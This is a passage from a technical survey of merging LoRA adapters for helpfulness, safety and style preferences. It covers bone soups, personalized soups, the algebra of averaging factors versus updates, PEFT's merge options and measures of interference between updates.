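The merging coefficients have to allow for the mixing. If a user wants weights μ₁ and μ₂, the developer chooses λ so that the ingredients' reward mixtures add up to them:

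βλ₁ + (1 − β)λ₂ = μ₁

(1 − β)λ₁ + βλ₂ = μ₂

In matrix form this is Bλ = μ, so λ = B⁻¹μ. For two rewards the solution is λ₁ = (μ₁ + β − 1)/(2β − 1), with λ₂ = 1 − λ₁. With β = 0.6, a user who wants reward weights of 0.6 and 0.4 gets the first ingredient alone, and one who wants equal weights gets half of each. A user who wants 0.7 and 0.3 needs coefficients of 1.5 and −0.5, which go past the first ingredient and away from the second, something ordinary soups never do.

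In the two-weight example, training on these mixtures with β = 0.6 gives ingredients at about (0.87, 0.06) and (0.94, 0.13). Their midpoint is (0.904, 0.096), which is almost exactly the best model for equal weights. The table compares β = 0.6 with other values, including β = 1, which is a rewarded soup. Higher scores are better, and the maximum is 0.

| Ingredients | Each score, equal weights | Coefficients for helpfulness only | Helpfulness score, helpfulness only |
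|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | −1.375 | 1 and 0 | 0 |
| β = 0.8 | −0.477 | 1.33 and −0.33 | −0.216 |
| β = 0.6 | −0.455 | 3 and −2 | −0.296 |
| Best possible model | −0.455 | – | 0 |

Mixing the rewards almost removes the error in the middle but creates a new one at the ends. A user who cares only about helpfulness would do better with the plain helpfulness model, and a user who cares only about safety would do better with the plain safety model. Large coefficients also amplify random training errors. If the two models being combined have independent errors of equal size, coefficients of 3 and −2 produce a combined error about 3.6 times as large as either one, while an equal average produces a smaller error.

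### Results on helpfulness and harmlessness

Xie and colleagues trained LoRA adapters on LLaMA-2-7B with PPO, using separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. The bone soup had a hypervolume of 1.24 (higher is better), against 1.06 for a rewarded soup. It also followed the user's weights more reliably. For every pair of settings they tested, the one with more weight on an objective scored higher on it, compared with 84% of pairs for the rewarded soup.

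Part of the improvement may come from a step that rewarded soups don't include. After merging, Xie and colleagues enlarged the whole update by 10% to 50%, choosing the amount on validation data, and found in their own test that this improved the front.

Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, repeated the comparison without that step, objecting that the published code chose the amount using data that overlapped with the training set. They also used LoRA adapters on Llama-2-7B, with β = 0.7 and prompts from the BeaverTails safety dataset. Over five training runs with different seeds, bone soups averaged a hypervolume of 9.475 and rewarded soups 8.790 (higher is better, but the scale differs from that of the original test). The gap is several times the variation between runs. This is better evidence than the original result because Lee and colleagues were promoting a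 rival method and had no reason to favour bone soups. Both tests scored answers with the reward models that had guided training.

Bone soups may not win for the reason the quadratic example suggests. When Xie and colleagues trained T5-large, a smaller model, to answer questions from a text, they found that training on mixed rewards was also more stable. PPO runs on factual accuracy alone drifted quickly from the starting model and had to stop early. An ingredient trained on a mixture dominated by factual accuracy was more accurate than one trained on accuracy alone. The bone soups' range extended beyond the single-reward models at the ends, the opposite of what happens in the table, where every run reaches its peak.

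The coefficients matter as well as the ingredients. When Xie and colleagues kept the mixed-reward ingredients but set λ = μ, the results on question answering were worse than a rewarded soup's for one pair of rewards and only slightly better for the other two. Without negative coefficients, the soup can't extrapolate beyond its ingredients, which are already compromises between the rewards.

Choosing β is harder than the original paper suggests. Xie and colleagues tried 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 in runs a fifth of the full length and kept the best. They report that all three beat rewarded soups. But Lee and colleagues found that the front collapsed on the assistant task at 0.6, the value that had worked best for question answering. They don't explain the collapse, but the large coefficients required at 0.6 are a plausible cause.

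With β fixed, a bone soup takes about as much GPU time to train as a rewarded soup. Lee and colleagues measured at least 18.8 GPU hours for the bone soup's two runs, against 18.5 for a rewarded soup and 102 for eleven MORLHF runs. The short runs to choose β could increase the bone soup's training time by as much as 60%.

The larger drawback is that the adapters can no longer be trained separately. Every training run needs both reward models, so one team can't train a safety adapter while another works on helpfulness. Adding a third objective changes every mixture, so all the ingredients must be retrained. Bone soups are therefore an option for a developer who controls all the training, but they can't repair a merge of two existing adapters.

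## Personalized soups: merging models trained on individual preferences

A soup of separately trained adapters saves the most training when there are many preferences to combine. In *Personalized Soups*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to preferences about how answers are written, such as their length or friendliness. They trained one adapter for each of six preferences and merged three at a time to suit a particular user. They asked people to judge the results, whereas Rame and colleagues had scored their language soups with reward models.

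### Six adapters for eight kinds of user

Each user picks one preference from each of three pairs, which gives eight possible combinations.

| Dimension | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | An elementary school student can easily understand the answer | Only a PhD student in the field could understand it |
| Informativeness | Concise | Very informative, with all the background |
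| Style | Friendly, witty and funny | Unfriendly |

Jang and colleagues built their training data by having Tulu-30B, an open instruction-following model, write pairs of answers to 10,000 prompts. GPT-4 then picked the answer in each pair that better fitted a single preference. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices and on some easier comparisons, which ranked an answer that fitted the preference above a neutral one, and a neutral one above an answer that went against it. They then used PPO to train the smaller Tulu-7B to write answers that the reward model scored highly. They used LoRA for both the reward models and the language models, so their results apply directly to adapters.

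The merge works as in a rewarded soup. The example command in Jang and colleagues' published code lists three adapters and no coefficients, which suggests that each adapter gets a share of one third. The command also includes the user's three preferences in the prompt, so the merged model gets them through both the prompt and its weights.

With d dimensions and two options in each, a soup needs 2d adapters to cover the 2ᵈ combinations users can choose from. With three dimensions, six adapters cover eight combinations, which is a small saving. With ten, 20 adapters cover 1,024. Helpfulness and safety are only two objectives, so a soup saves little.

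### Prompted-MORL: one model for every combination

The main rival in the paper is a single model that learns all the combinations and reads the user's choice from the prompt. Jang and colleagues call it Prompted-MORL. Each training step works as follows:

1. Take a training prompt and add three sentences that describe one combination of preferences.
2. Let the model write an answer.
3. Score the answer three times with one reward model, once for each preference.
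4. Average the three scores and use the result as the reward for PPO.

The researchers also tried separate reward models for step 3, but a single reward model worked better. They suspect that scores from separate reward models are hard to put on a common scale. A soup avoids this problem during training, because each run uses only one reward.

Prompted-MORL always takes one training run, but if the model must see every combination of preferences, the number that run has to cover grows exponentially. The model may not need to see them all, because it reads preferences in words and might handle a combination it wasn't trained on. Jang and colleagues' experiment doesn't settle this, because when they added two more styles, sassy and sarcastic, they retrained Prompted-MORL on all 16 resulting combinations.

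### What the judges preferred

The test used 50 open-ended questions from the Koala evaluation set, edited to remove any requests about style. For each combination, a judge compared two models' answers on each of the three preferences separately. A model gained a point for each preference on which its answer was better, lost a point for each on which it was worse, and won if its total was positive. The win rates exclude ties. GPT-4 made 400 comparisons for each pair of methods, and 24 crowdworkers made 240.

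The table gives each method's average win rate against the other five.

| Method | GPT-4 as judge | People as judges |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu-7B with no preferences | 44.0% | 42.4% |
| Ordinary RLHF, trained on general quality | 43.6% | 46.7% |
| Tulu-7B with the preferences in the prompt | 51.7% | 44.7% |
| Fine-tuning on answers that GPT-4 had picked | 53.0% | 52.2% |
| Prompted-MORL | 52.5% | 58.7% |
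| Personalized soup | 55.2% | 55.3% |

GPT-4 ranked the soup first overall, while human judges preferred Prompted-MORL. In direct comparisons between the two methods, the soup won 53.0% of the time when GPT-4 judged but only 43.8% when people did.

Neither direct result is far from an even split. GPT-4 preferred the soup in 174 of the 328 comparisons that weren't ties, and crowdworkers preferred Prompted-MORL in 86 of 153. If the methods were equally good and the comparisons independent, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as GPT-4's about 29% of the time and at least as uneven as the crowdworkers' about 15% of the time. The comparisons aren't fully independent, because the same questions recur in every combination.

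GPT-4 and the human judges also disagreed less than the totals suggest. They favored the same method on six of the eight combinations. They differed most on answers meant to be expert, concise and unfriendly, where GPT-4 preferred the soup by 25 to 10 and people preferred Prompted-MORL by 10 to 7. Without that combination, GPT-4's total would be almost even, at 149 to 144.

Another problem is that, for several pairs of methods, the human win rates Jang and colleagues report don't match the win and loss counts in their appendix. Recalculating from the counts gives averages of 57.2% for Prompted-MORL and 54.2% for the soup, so Prompted-MORL still ranks higher. The safest reading is that the two methods follow style preferences about equally well.

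The comparison with prompting alone is more useful for judging what merging adds, because the soup also gets the preferences in its prompt. GPT-4 preferred the soup in 55.0% of these comparisons. The reported figure for human raters is 62.5%, but the counts give 55.1%. Merging therefore seems to help a little. Even these results may slightly overstate the benefit, because the researchers used the 50 test questions to choose a checkpoint for each trained model, and the prompted model had no checkpoints to choose from.

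With 16 combinations, the soup's win rate over Prompted-MORL rose to 59.1%. GPT-4 was the only judge in that test, so the result doesn't show whether people would have agreed.

More recent studies find that language models are good at judging whether an answer suits a user. In *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026), a model's choice matched the majority of human annotators in 90% of 419 comparisons. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports 97.5% agreement over 2,830 pairs. But those pairs were easy to tell apart. On a scale from 0 to 1, people rated the better answers 0.97 on average and the worse ones 0.12. A model can judge nearly all such pairs correctly and still pick the wrong winner between two methods as close as these.

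### General helpfulness

Jang and colleagues also had GPT-4 compare the models on general helpfulness, regardless of the user's preferences. Ordinary RLHF won, which is unsurprising because it was the only method trained for general helpfulness. The soup and Prompted-MORL were about as helpful as the original Tulu-7B, so they improved personalization without the gain in general quality that RLHF provides. Prompting alone did clearly worse than the other methods.

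Some sample answers show that the main test depended little on accuracy. When asked whether a banana is a fruit or a herb, a soup for simple, informative and sassy answers produced the claim that the ancient Greeks and Romans sent love letters with bananas. A soup for simple, concise and friendly answers produced "Don't be a herhang goiter, just eat the banana!" The paper doesn't show how the unmerged models answered, so the mistakes may come from Tulu-7B rather than from merging.

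### Later tests of merging for individual users

*CLIPer* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used the soup as a baseline, with the same six preferences and the same Tulu-7B model. Its method leaves the language model unchanged and uses a small classifier to raise the probability of words that fit the user's preferences. Here too the result depended on the judge. With two preferences combined, the soup won about 32% of comparisons according to a reward model and 53% according to GPT-4o-mini. The classifier's training data had been selected using the same reward model, so that model's scores probably favoured the classifier.

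With three preferences, the soup's win rate fell to about 20% according to the reward model and 44% according to GPT-4o-mini. Plain prompting held up better and stayed nearly level with the classifier according to GPT-4o-mini. This is hard to reconcile with Jang and colleagues' finding that the soup beats prompting, and it suggests that merging works less well as the number of preferences grows. One likely reason is that each adapter's share shrinks from a half to a third. Interference may also contribute. *Personality Vector* (2025) merged weight changes for five personality traits and found less control over each trait, which it attributed to overlap between the changes.

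Equal shares are also a crude choice, because users care about some preferences more than others. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Coefficients*, estimate the shares from a user's choices between pairs of answers. Let d be the difference between two answers' scores on every reward, after normalisation, and w the user's unknown preference weights. The chance that the user prefers the first answer is

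σ( wᵀd / τ )

where τ sets how consistently the user follows those weights. This is the Bradley–Terry model again, except that the rewards are already known and the weights are what has to be learned. Shen and colleagues start from the assumption that all rewards probably matter equally, update it after each choice, and use the average of the remaining plausible weights as the merging coefficients. With no choices to learn from, the method returns an equal merge.

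They trained between 16 and 29 LoRA adapters for each of three tasks, on models of 2 to 4 billion parameters, and used larger language models to simulate the users. After 100 choices, the fitted merge beat an equal-weight merge in 92% of decided comparisons on radiology summaries, 77% on image captions and 64% on stories. So the coefficients matter a good deal, at least with that many adapters.

A merge still usually lost to a model trained for the individual user. The fitted merge won only 38% of comparisons on summaries, 8% on captions and 36% on stories against a model that Shen and colleagues trained with DPO on the same 100 choices. With 500 choices, it won 58% on summaries and roughly tied on stories, but still lost badly on captions. An equal merge did about as well as the fitted merge on captions and better on stories when its prompt included a list of principles that another language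 model had drawn from the 100 choices.

*Spectral Souping* (Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2026) also compared merging with training for each user. Its method combines the outputs of LoRA-trained models, and it reached 72% to 88% of the performance of RLHF on an individual simulated user's feedback, depending on the task. It beat personalized soups even after the researchers tuned the soups' coefficients. These results suggest that a parameter merge only approximates individual training, though it takes less compute. That is still valuable to a company with millions of users, which can't train a model for each of them.

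### Why style is a poor stand-in for safety

The conflicting preferences that Jang and colleagues describe belong to different users. One person wants a simple answer and another an expert one, and no soup has to combine the two. The three preferences within a soup are largely unrelated. Su and colleagues checked this with reward scores and found strong negative correlations between opposites, such as concise and verbose, but usually low correlations between preferences from different dimensions. Helpfulness and safety can conflict within a single answer, as in the question about becoming a serial killer, so a soup's success with style is weak evidence that it can handle that kind of conflict.

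Style also comes in degrees. If a merge gives the friendliness adapter a third of its strength, the answers may be a little less warm, which is a small loss to a user who wanted more warmth. But a safety adapter at a third of its strength might refuse most dangerous requests and comply with a few, and even one set of working instructions for a weapon may be unacceptable, however good the other answers are.

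The scoring rule in the personalized soups test has the same weakness. An answer wins if it is better on two preferences and worse on one, no matter how much worse. If the three criteria were clarity, humour and safety, a clear and funny guide to poisoning someone would beat a dull refusal by two points to one. Counting points this way is reasonable for style but not for safety. The Koala questions would hardly have tested safety anyway, since most were about everyday topics such as holidays in Switzerland and the uses of carbon fibre.

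The right amount of caution also depends more on the question than style preferences do. Someone who likes short answers probably wants them for most questions, so one fixed set of coefficients can serve that person well. Caution is useful on dangerous requests but causes over-refusal on harmless ones. Kong and colleagues searched for the best merging coefficients for each prompt and found that they varied even when the user's preference weights stayed the same. A personalized soup keeps its coefficients fixed for each user, so it applies the same share of the safety adapter to a request for a recipe as to a request for help making explosives.

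## Why averaging LoRA factors differs from averaging their updates

A soup adds up the adapters' updates, each multiplied by its merging coefficient. An adapter file, however, stores its update as two factors, B and A. Averaging the Bs and the As separately is an obvious shortcut that gives a new adapter of the same size, but it produces a different model from the soup, and sometimes a much worse one.

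The formula in *Rewarded soups* fits both procedures, so anyone who applies it to adapters has to choose between them. It averages updates if θ stands for all the network's weights, and factors if θ stands only for the parameters that training changes.

### The size of the difference

Take two adapters of the same rank, with factors B₁, A₁ and B₂, A₂, and set the scaling α/r to 1 to keep the formulas short. With coefficients λ and 1 − λ, averaging the updates gives

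λB₁A₁ + (1 − λ)B₂A₂

Averaging the factors and then multiplying them gives

(λB₁ + (1 − λ)B₂)(λA₁ + (1 − λ)A₂) = λ²B₁A₁ + (1 − λ)²B₂A₂ + λ(1 − λ)(B₁A₂ + B₂A₁)

To compare the two, subtract the second from the first. B₁A₁ is left with the coefficient λ − λ², which equals λ(1 − λ). B₂A₂ is left with (1 − λ) − (1 − λ)², which is also λ(1 − λ). The whole difference is therefore λ(1 − λ)(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ − B₁A₂ − B₂A₁), and the bracket factorises:

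averaged factors = λB₁A₁ + (1 − λ)B₂A₂ − λ(1 − λ)(B₁ − B₂)(A₁ − A₂)

The last term is the error. For a given pair of adapters, it is largest at equal shares, where λ(1 − λ) is 0.25. At shares of 0.9 and 0.1, λ(1 − λ) is 0.09. The error disappears if the adapters have the same B or the same A, because one of the brackets is then zero.

### A rank-1 example

Consider a layer with two inputs and two outputs, and two adapters of rank 1:

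- Helpfulness: B₁ = (1, 0)ᵀ and A₁ = (1, 0)
- Safety: B₂ = (0, 1)ᵀ and A₂ = (0, 1)

In any adapter, A determines which inputs have an effect and B determines which outputs change. In this example, the helpfulness adapter adds the first input to the first output, and the safety adapter adds the second input to the second output. The table shows three ways to merge them with equal weight. The third multiplies each factor by √½ instead of ½.

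| Method | Merged update (rows) | Output for input (1, 0) | Output for input (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged updates | (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5) | (0.5, 0) | (0, 0.5) |
| Averaged factors | (0.25, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| Factors with square-root weights | (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |

Averaging the updates keeps both adapters' behaviour at half strength, whereas both factor merges produce the same output whichever input is active. If the first input were high for requests that need a detailed answer and the second for dangerous requests, this layer's update would no longer distinguish between the two kinds of request after a factor merge.

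Part of this loss is unavoidable at rank 1. The averaged update has rank 2, so no pair of rank-1 factors can reproduce it. Likewise, the average of two rank-8 updates can have a rank of up to 16, so a merged adapter of rank 8 usually can't reproduce it exactly.

### One update, many possible factors

Reversing the sign of both factors leaves the update unchanged, because (−B)(−A) = BA. Adapters with factors (B, A) and (−B, −A) therefore behave identically, and averaging their updates returns the same update. Averaging their factors gives zero, which removes the adapter. This matches the identity, which gives an error of ¼ × 2B × 2A = BA, the entire update.

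Training can produce such pairs. The usual distributions for A's random starting values are as likely to produce −A as A. If two runs use the same data in the same order and differ only in the sign of A's starting values, every training step changes B and A by opposite amounts in the two runs, which end with (B, A) and (−B, −A).

Sign reversal is one case of a general ambiguity. For any invertible r × r matrix R, the factors BR and R⁻¹A give the same update as B and A. Other cases include doubling B while halving A, and reordering B's columns and A's rows in the same way. An average of factors therefore depends on which equivalent factors represent each adapter, a choice that has no effect on how either adapter behaves.

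The next table shows the strength of an adapter's update in an equal merge with each of four other adapters, where 1 is full strength.

| Second adapter | Averaged updates | Averaged factors | Square-root weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Copy with B doubled and A halved | 1 | 1.125 | 2.25 |
| Copy with both signs reversed | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Blank adapter, all zeros | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

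A developer can find out which formula a merging program uses by running these cases. When averaging factors, it also helps to start both training runs from the same random A, because A₁ − A₂ is then initially zero and the error grows only as A₁ and A₂ move apart.

### Cross terms and shrinking updates

One of two problems with averaging the factors is that it introduces the cross terms B₁A₂ and B₂A₁, which make one adapter's changes when the input matches what the other adapter learned to detect. Neither training run included these combinations.

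Averaging the factors also scales each adapter's own update incorrectly. The update should have weight λᵢ, but it gets λᵢ² because the coefficient multiplies both factors. With weights of 0.75 for helpfulness and 0.25 for safety, the helpfulness update gets 0.5625 and the safety update gets 0.0625. The ratio is then 9 to 1 instead of 3 to 1, and the safety update has a quarter of its intended weight. With N equally weighted adapters, each update gets 1/N² instead of 1/N.

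Square-root weights correct the scale. Multiplying both factors of each adapter by √λᵢ gives

(√λ₁B₁ + √λ₂B₂)(√λ₁A₁ + √λ₂A₂) = λ₁B₁A₁ + λ₂B₂A₂ + √(λ₁λ₂)(B₁A₂ + B₂A₁)

Each adapter's own update now has its intended share, but the cross terms are larger than before. Their coefficient rises from 0.25 to 0.5 at equal shares, and from about 0.19 to about 0.43 at shares of 0.75 and 0.25. For N adapters in equal shares, the square-root merge is N times the averaged-factor merge, so the proportion of cross terms is the same in both.

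Square-root weights can also make the merged update too strong. If two adapters are identical, each cross term is another copy of the trained update, so an equal merge has twice the intended strength. If they share only A, an equal merge gives (B₁ + B₂)A, which is again twice the average update. In both cases, averaging the factors without square roots gives the exact average update.

### The options in the PEFT library

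PEFT (parameter-efficient fine-tuning) is a widely used open-source library from the AI company Hugging Face. Its function for merging LoRA adapters lets the developer choose how to combine them. Hugging Face's *PEFT welcomes new merging methods* describes three basic options: linear, cat and svd.

| Option | Merged update | Rank | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear | (√λ₁B₁ + √λ₂B₂)(√λ₁A₁ + √λ₂A₂) | r, which must be the same for both adapters | Very little |
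| cat | λ₁B₁A₁ + λ₂B₂A₂, exactly | r₁ + r₂ | Very little computation, but a larger adapter |
| svd | The closest match to λ₁B₁A₁ + λ₂B₂A₂ at the chosen rank | Chosen by the developer; by default the larger of r₁ and r₂ | A lot of GPU memory, and about 1.5 minutes for adapters of an image model |

Hugging Face describes the linear option as a weighted sum of the A and B matrices, without mentioning the square roots. According to *Mostly Reading* (Pulici, Chu and colleagues, 2026), version 0.18.1 of the library multiplies both factors of each adapter by the square root of the product of its coefficient and its scaling α/r, then gives the merged adapter a scaling of 1. The linear option therefore has cross terms but not the scale fault.

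The main merging example in PEFT's LoRA documentation uses the linear option, with a share of 0.7 for an adapter trained on example answers and 0.3 for one trained with DPO. Each cross term then has a coefficient of √(0.7 × 0.3), or about 0.46, which is larger than the DPO adapter's 0.3.

The cat method, short for concatenation, places B₁ and B₂ side by side in one wide matrix and stacks λ₁A₁ on top of λ₂A₂ in one tall matrix. In the product of these two matrices, the columns from B₁ multiply only the rows from A₁, and the columns from B₂ multiply only the rows from A₂, so there are no cross terms. The method also works when the adapters have different ranks.

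The extra size matters when a developer merges dozens of adapters, which Hugging Face warns can run a GPU out of memory, but it hardly matters for one helpfulness adapter and one safety adapter. At rank 8, the merged adapter for a 4096 by 4096 matrix has 131,072 numbers, the same as the two originals combined and 1/128 as many as the full matrix. Once the developer has added the update to the base model's weights, the rank doesn't affect speed. Hugging Face recommends trying cat first.

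The coefficients still matter when adapters are combined with cat. Pulici and colleagues cite a case in which concatenating three adapters at full strength made performance collapse, because the total change to the model was three times too large. Dividing each factor by √3 restored most of the lost performance.

The svd option starts from the exact average and reduces its rank. Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits a matrix into independent directions, each with a size, and the library keeps only the largest. According to the documentation, this option doesn't support the 16-bit number formats in which developers often load language models. The average of two rank-8 updates has a rank of at most 16, so a program could in principle avoid much of the computation by finding the directions from a 16 by 16 matrix instead of the full one.

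Truncating with SVD keeps whatever changes the weights most, which isn't always what matters most for behaviour. In the rank-1 example with shares of 0.6 for helpfulness and 0.4 for safety, the exact average has two directions, of sizes 0.6 and 0.4. Cutting it to rank 1 keeps the helpfulness adapter at its full share and deletes the safety adapter. Real adapters overlap and have more directions, so one would rarely be lost completely. But if the safety adapter's update is smaller than the helpfulness adapter's, SVD tends to drop more of it.

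PEFT also has versions of these options that delete or adjust some entries before merging, as the next section describes. For two of these, TIES and DARE, Hugging Face's *Model merging* suggests starting with a coefficient of 1 for every adapter, and says that values above 1 often work better because they preserve the correct scale. These coefficients therefore mean something different from the shares in a soup, which sum to 1.

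### How much the cross terms cost

The strongest evidence against merging factors comes from image classification. *Decouple and Orthogonalize* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained LoRA adapters for eight tasks, such as reading house numbers and recognising traffic signs, and merged them. On the vision model ViT-B/32, merging the updates gave an average accuracy of 74.1%, and merging the factors gave 62.4%. The model scored 48.1% with no adapter, so merging the factors lost almost half of the gain from merging the updates.

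Zheng and colleagues put the typical loss at more than 10%, but it varied by model and task. The loss was 11.7 percentage points on ViT-B/32, 9.6 on ViT-B/16 and 4.1 on ViT-L/14, the largest model. On ViT-B/32, accuracy fell from 87.7% to 70.3% on satellite images but only from 63.4% to 61.4% on photographs of scenes.

Zheng and colleagues merge factors with the formula β(B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂), where β scales the trained updates and the cross terms equally. As written, this formula avoids the scale fault, so the loss comes from the cross terms, which they regard as noise. Merging eight adapters produces 56 cross terms and only eight trained updates, while merging two produces two of each. A merge of one helpfulness adapter and one safety adapter should therefore be less affected by this noise.

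Tang, Yadav and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *LoRA Merging with SVD*, an ICML workshop paper. They call merging the factors "direct merging" and merging the updates "multiplied merging". Multiplied merging performed better and showed linear mode connectivity, and they attribute direct merging's weaker performance to the cross terms. They recommend multiplied merging followed by an SVD to turn the result back into a small adapter.

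Pulici and colleagues dispute that explanation. Tang and colleagues merged adapters for eight vision tasks. When they used averaging, merging the factors directly gave each adapter's own update a share of 1/64 instead of 1/8, so the gap they measured reflects both the cross terms and the shrunken updates. As a control, they merged the multiplied updates and added random noise with the same average size and spread as the cross terms. This kept the trained updates at their proper size, so it didn't test the effect of shrinking them.

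Pulici and colleagues had made the same mistake. They trained one rank-8 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each of 150 Wikipedia articles and merged between 2 and 32 of them. Their first program divided both factors by N. Scores fell steadily as the number of adapters grew, and they thought merging factors caused the drop until they tried square-root weights.

The table shows results for articles on different subjects. The model answered questions with the article included in its prompt, and a score of 1 means the merged adapter did as well as the adapter trained on that article.

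| Adapters merged | Averaged factors | Square-root weights | Averaged updates, cut to rank 8 | One unrelated adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| 8 | 0.71 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 16 | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 32 | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

The model with no adapter scored about 0.61, so averaging the factors of 32 adapters had removed almost all of their effect. Correcting the scale restored nearly all of it. With the scale corrected, factor merging scored between 0.035 above and 0.008 below update merging in the nine settings tested. The comparison slightly favours factor merging, because cutting the averaged updates to rank 8 also caused a loss, though never more than 0.034.

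The cross terms did almost no harm, which is surprising given how large they should be. If they were about as large as the trained updates and unrelated to one another, the cross terms in a square-root merge of 32 adapters would together be about 5.6 times as large as the combined trained updates. Pulici and colleagues suggest that their adapters had learned to respond to similar inputs, so the cross terms partly repeated what the adapters had in common, but they haven't tested this.

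The last column of the table suggests another reason for caution, since an adapter trained on an unrelated article did nearly as well as the merges. It did so because all the adapters had learned the same general skill of finding answers in a text. Testing that skill reveals little about whether merging preserves what is specific to each adapter, which matters for helpfulness and safety because those adapters learn different things.

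Pulici and colleagues therefore ran a second test, in which the model had to fill in missing facts without seeing the article. The two merging methods again scored about the same on average. But with 16 or more adapters, every merge kept only 12% to 16% of what the individual adapters had gained over the base model, too little for any harm from the cross terms to show clearly. A single adapter trained on all the articles achieved 94% of that gain.

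In the fact test with just two adapters, the case closest to a helpfulness and safety merge, averaged updates scored 1.09 and square-root weights 1.01 for articles from different subjects. For articles from the same subject, the scores were 1.21 and 1.15. Both comparisons favour averaging the updates, but each used only five pairs of articles, so the differences could easily be due to chance.

In another language experiment, *LoRA Soups* (Prabhakar, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that concatenation with optimised coefficients was the best way to combine adapters for different skills. On maths word problems that need code, it beat other ways of merging models by 43% on average. The optimised coefficients may account for some of that advantage. The scale fault may too, because the paper's formula for linear merging puts the coefficient on both factors, as Pulici and colleagues point out.

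The scale fault is clearly harmful and easy to fix. The harm from the cross terms is much less certain, ranging from about ten percentage points in some vision models to almost nothing in Llama. None of these experiments merged a helpfulness adapter with a safety adapter. With only two adapters, a developer doesn't need to know how harmful the cross terms are, because concatenation removes them with almost no overhead.

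### Exact methods from federated learning

In federated learning, several organisations train a shared model without sharing their data. With LoRA, each one trains an adapter, a server averages the adapters, and everyone continues training from the average. If the server averages the factors, the error recurs in every round. Researchers have developed three ways to avoid this error. All three reproduce the average of the updates exactly, so they also reproduce any conflict between those updates.

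**A shared, frozen A.** Every organisation uses the same random A, never changes it, and trains only B. The average is then exact:

λB₁A + (1 − λ)B₂A = (λB₁ + (1 − λ)B₂)A

If the adapters share a frozen, random A, the merged adapter keeps rank r, and for a square matrix, training updates half as many parameters as usual. But each adapter can respond only to the r input directions in A. PEFT includes LoRA-FA, a training method that freezes A to save memory. Two developers could use it to train a helpfulness adapter and a safety adapter separately if they agreed on the same starting A, rank and scaling. When merging, they would have to avoid PEFT's linear option because it scales the factors by square roots of the merging weights.

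Freezing a shared B works equally well. MiCA, a newer option in the PEFT library, computes B from the base model's weights and trains only A. Adapters with the same base model and rank should therefore have the same B without coordination. But MiCA is mainly meant for further pretraining on new knowledge, not for training on preferences.

In **stacking**, the server concatenates the factors, as `cat` does. This works for existing adapters, whatever their ranks, but the merged adapter grows with every organisation that takes part. To prevent further growth in later rounds, the server can add the merged update to the base weights and have everyone start again with a new, small adapter.

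**A residual correction.** The server averages the factors, then adds the missing part to the frozen weights. For two adapters, the identity gives that part directly:

W = W₀ + λ(1 − λ)(B₁ − B₂)(A₁ − A₂) + (λB₁ + (1 − λ)B₂)(λA₁ + (1 − λ)A₂)

In the rank-1 example, the correction has rows (0.25, −0.25) and (−0.25, 0.25). Adding it to the product of the averaged factors, whose four entries are all 0.25, gives 0.5 on the diagonal and zero elsewhere, which is the correct average. The correction for two adapters has rank at most r, so the server can send it in the same compact form as an adapter. For N adapters, its rank can reach (N − 1)r.

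Unlike stacking, this method allows training to continue from the averaged factors at rank r, but it changes everyone's base weights and needs a new correction for each new choice of λ. It can also produce a poor starting point for further training. If each factor in one adapter is the negative of the matching factor in the other, the averaged factors are both zero and the correction contains the whole update. The model still behaves correctly, but the adapter can't be trained further because both of its factors are zero.

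## Reducing interference after training

An exact average preserves everything both adapters learned, including changes that work against each other. Adding the helpfulness update can make a model less safe, and adding the safety update can make it less helpful. Researchers call these losses interference. Several methods are meant to reduce it by editing the updates before adding them, without retraining the adapters. These methods were mostly developed to merge models for unrelated tasks, so some of their assumptions fit helpfulness and safety badly.

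### Measuring conflict between two updates

Consider two updates to the same four weights:

- Helpfulness: (0.8, 0.4, −0.1, 0.2)
- Safety: (−0.3, 0.2, 0.25, −0.05)

The adapters move three of the four weights in opposite directions, so adding their updates partly cancels both. Sign agreement, the share of weights that both updates move in the same direction, is 25% here. Unrelated updates would agree on about half of their signs by chance, so only a figure well below 50% suggests that two adapters oppose each other.

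A second problem is that the two updates differ in size. The usual measure of an update's size is its norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The helpfulness update has a norm of 0.92 and the safety update has a norm of 0.44, a ratio of 2.1, so the helpfulness update has more influence when the two are averaged equally. Zheng and colleagues found that LoRA updates for different tasks vary more in size than updates from full fine-tuning, and that merges were worse when the sizes differed more.

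Cosine similarity measures how closely two updates point in the same direction, regardless of their size. It equals the sum of the products of their corresponding entries, divided by the product of their norms. A value of 1 means the same direction, −1 means opposite directions, and 0 means the updates are orthogonal, or at right angles. In the example, the cosine similarity is −0.48.

These measures treat an update as a list of numbers, but a layer uses it as a matrix. SVD splits the matrix into components. Each component has an input direction, which determines the inputs it responds to, an output direction, which determines what it changes, and a strength. Two updates can interfere when they respond to similar inputs and change similar outputs. Gargiulo, Crisostomi and colleagues (2025), in *Task Singular Vectors*, measure this overlap with the score

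‖(UᵀU − I) Σ (VᵀV − I)‖₁

The columns of U are the output directions of all the updates, the columns of V are their input directions, Σ contains the strengths, and I is the identity matrix. The score is zero if either the output directions or the input directions of two updates are orthogonal, because UᵀU − I or VᵀV − I is then zero. As the supplement to *Task Singular Vectors* explains, overlap can be constructive or destructive. The score doesn't distinguish between the two, because reversing every sign in one update leaves it unchanged.

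### Why low cosine similarity doesn't rule out conflict

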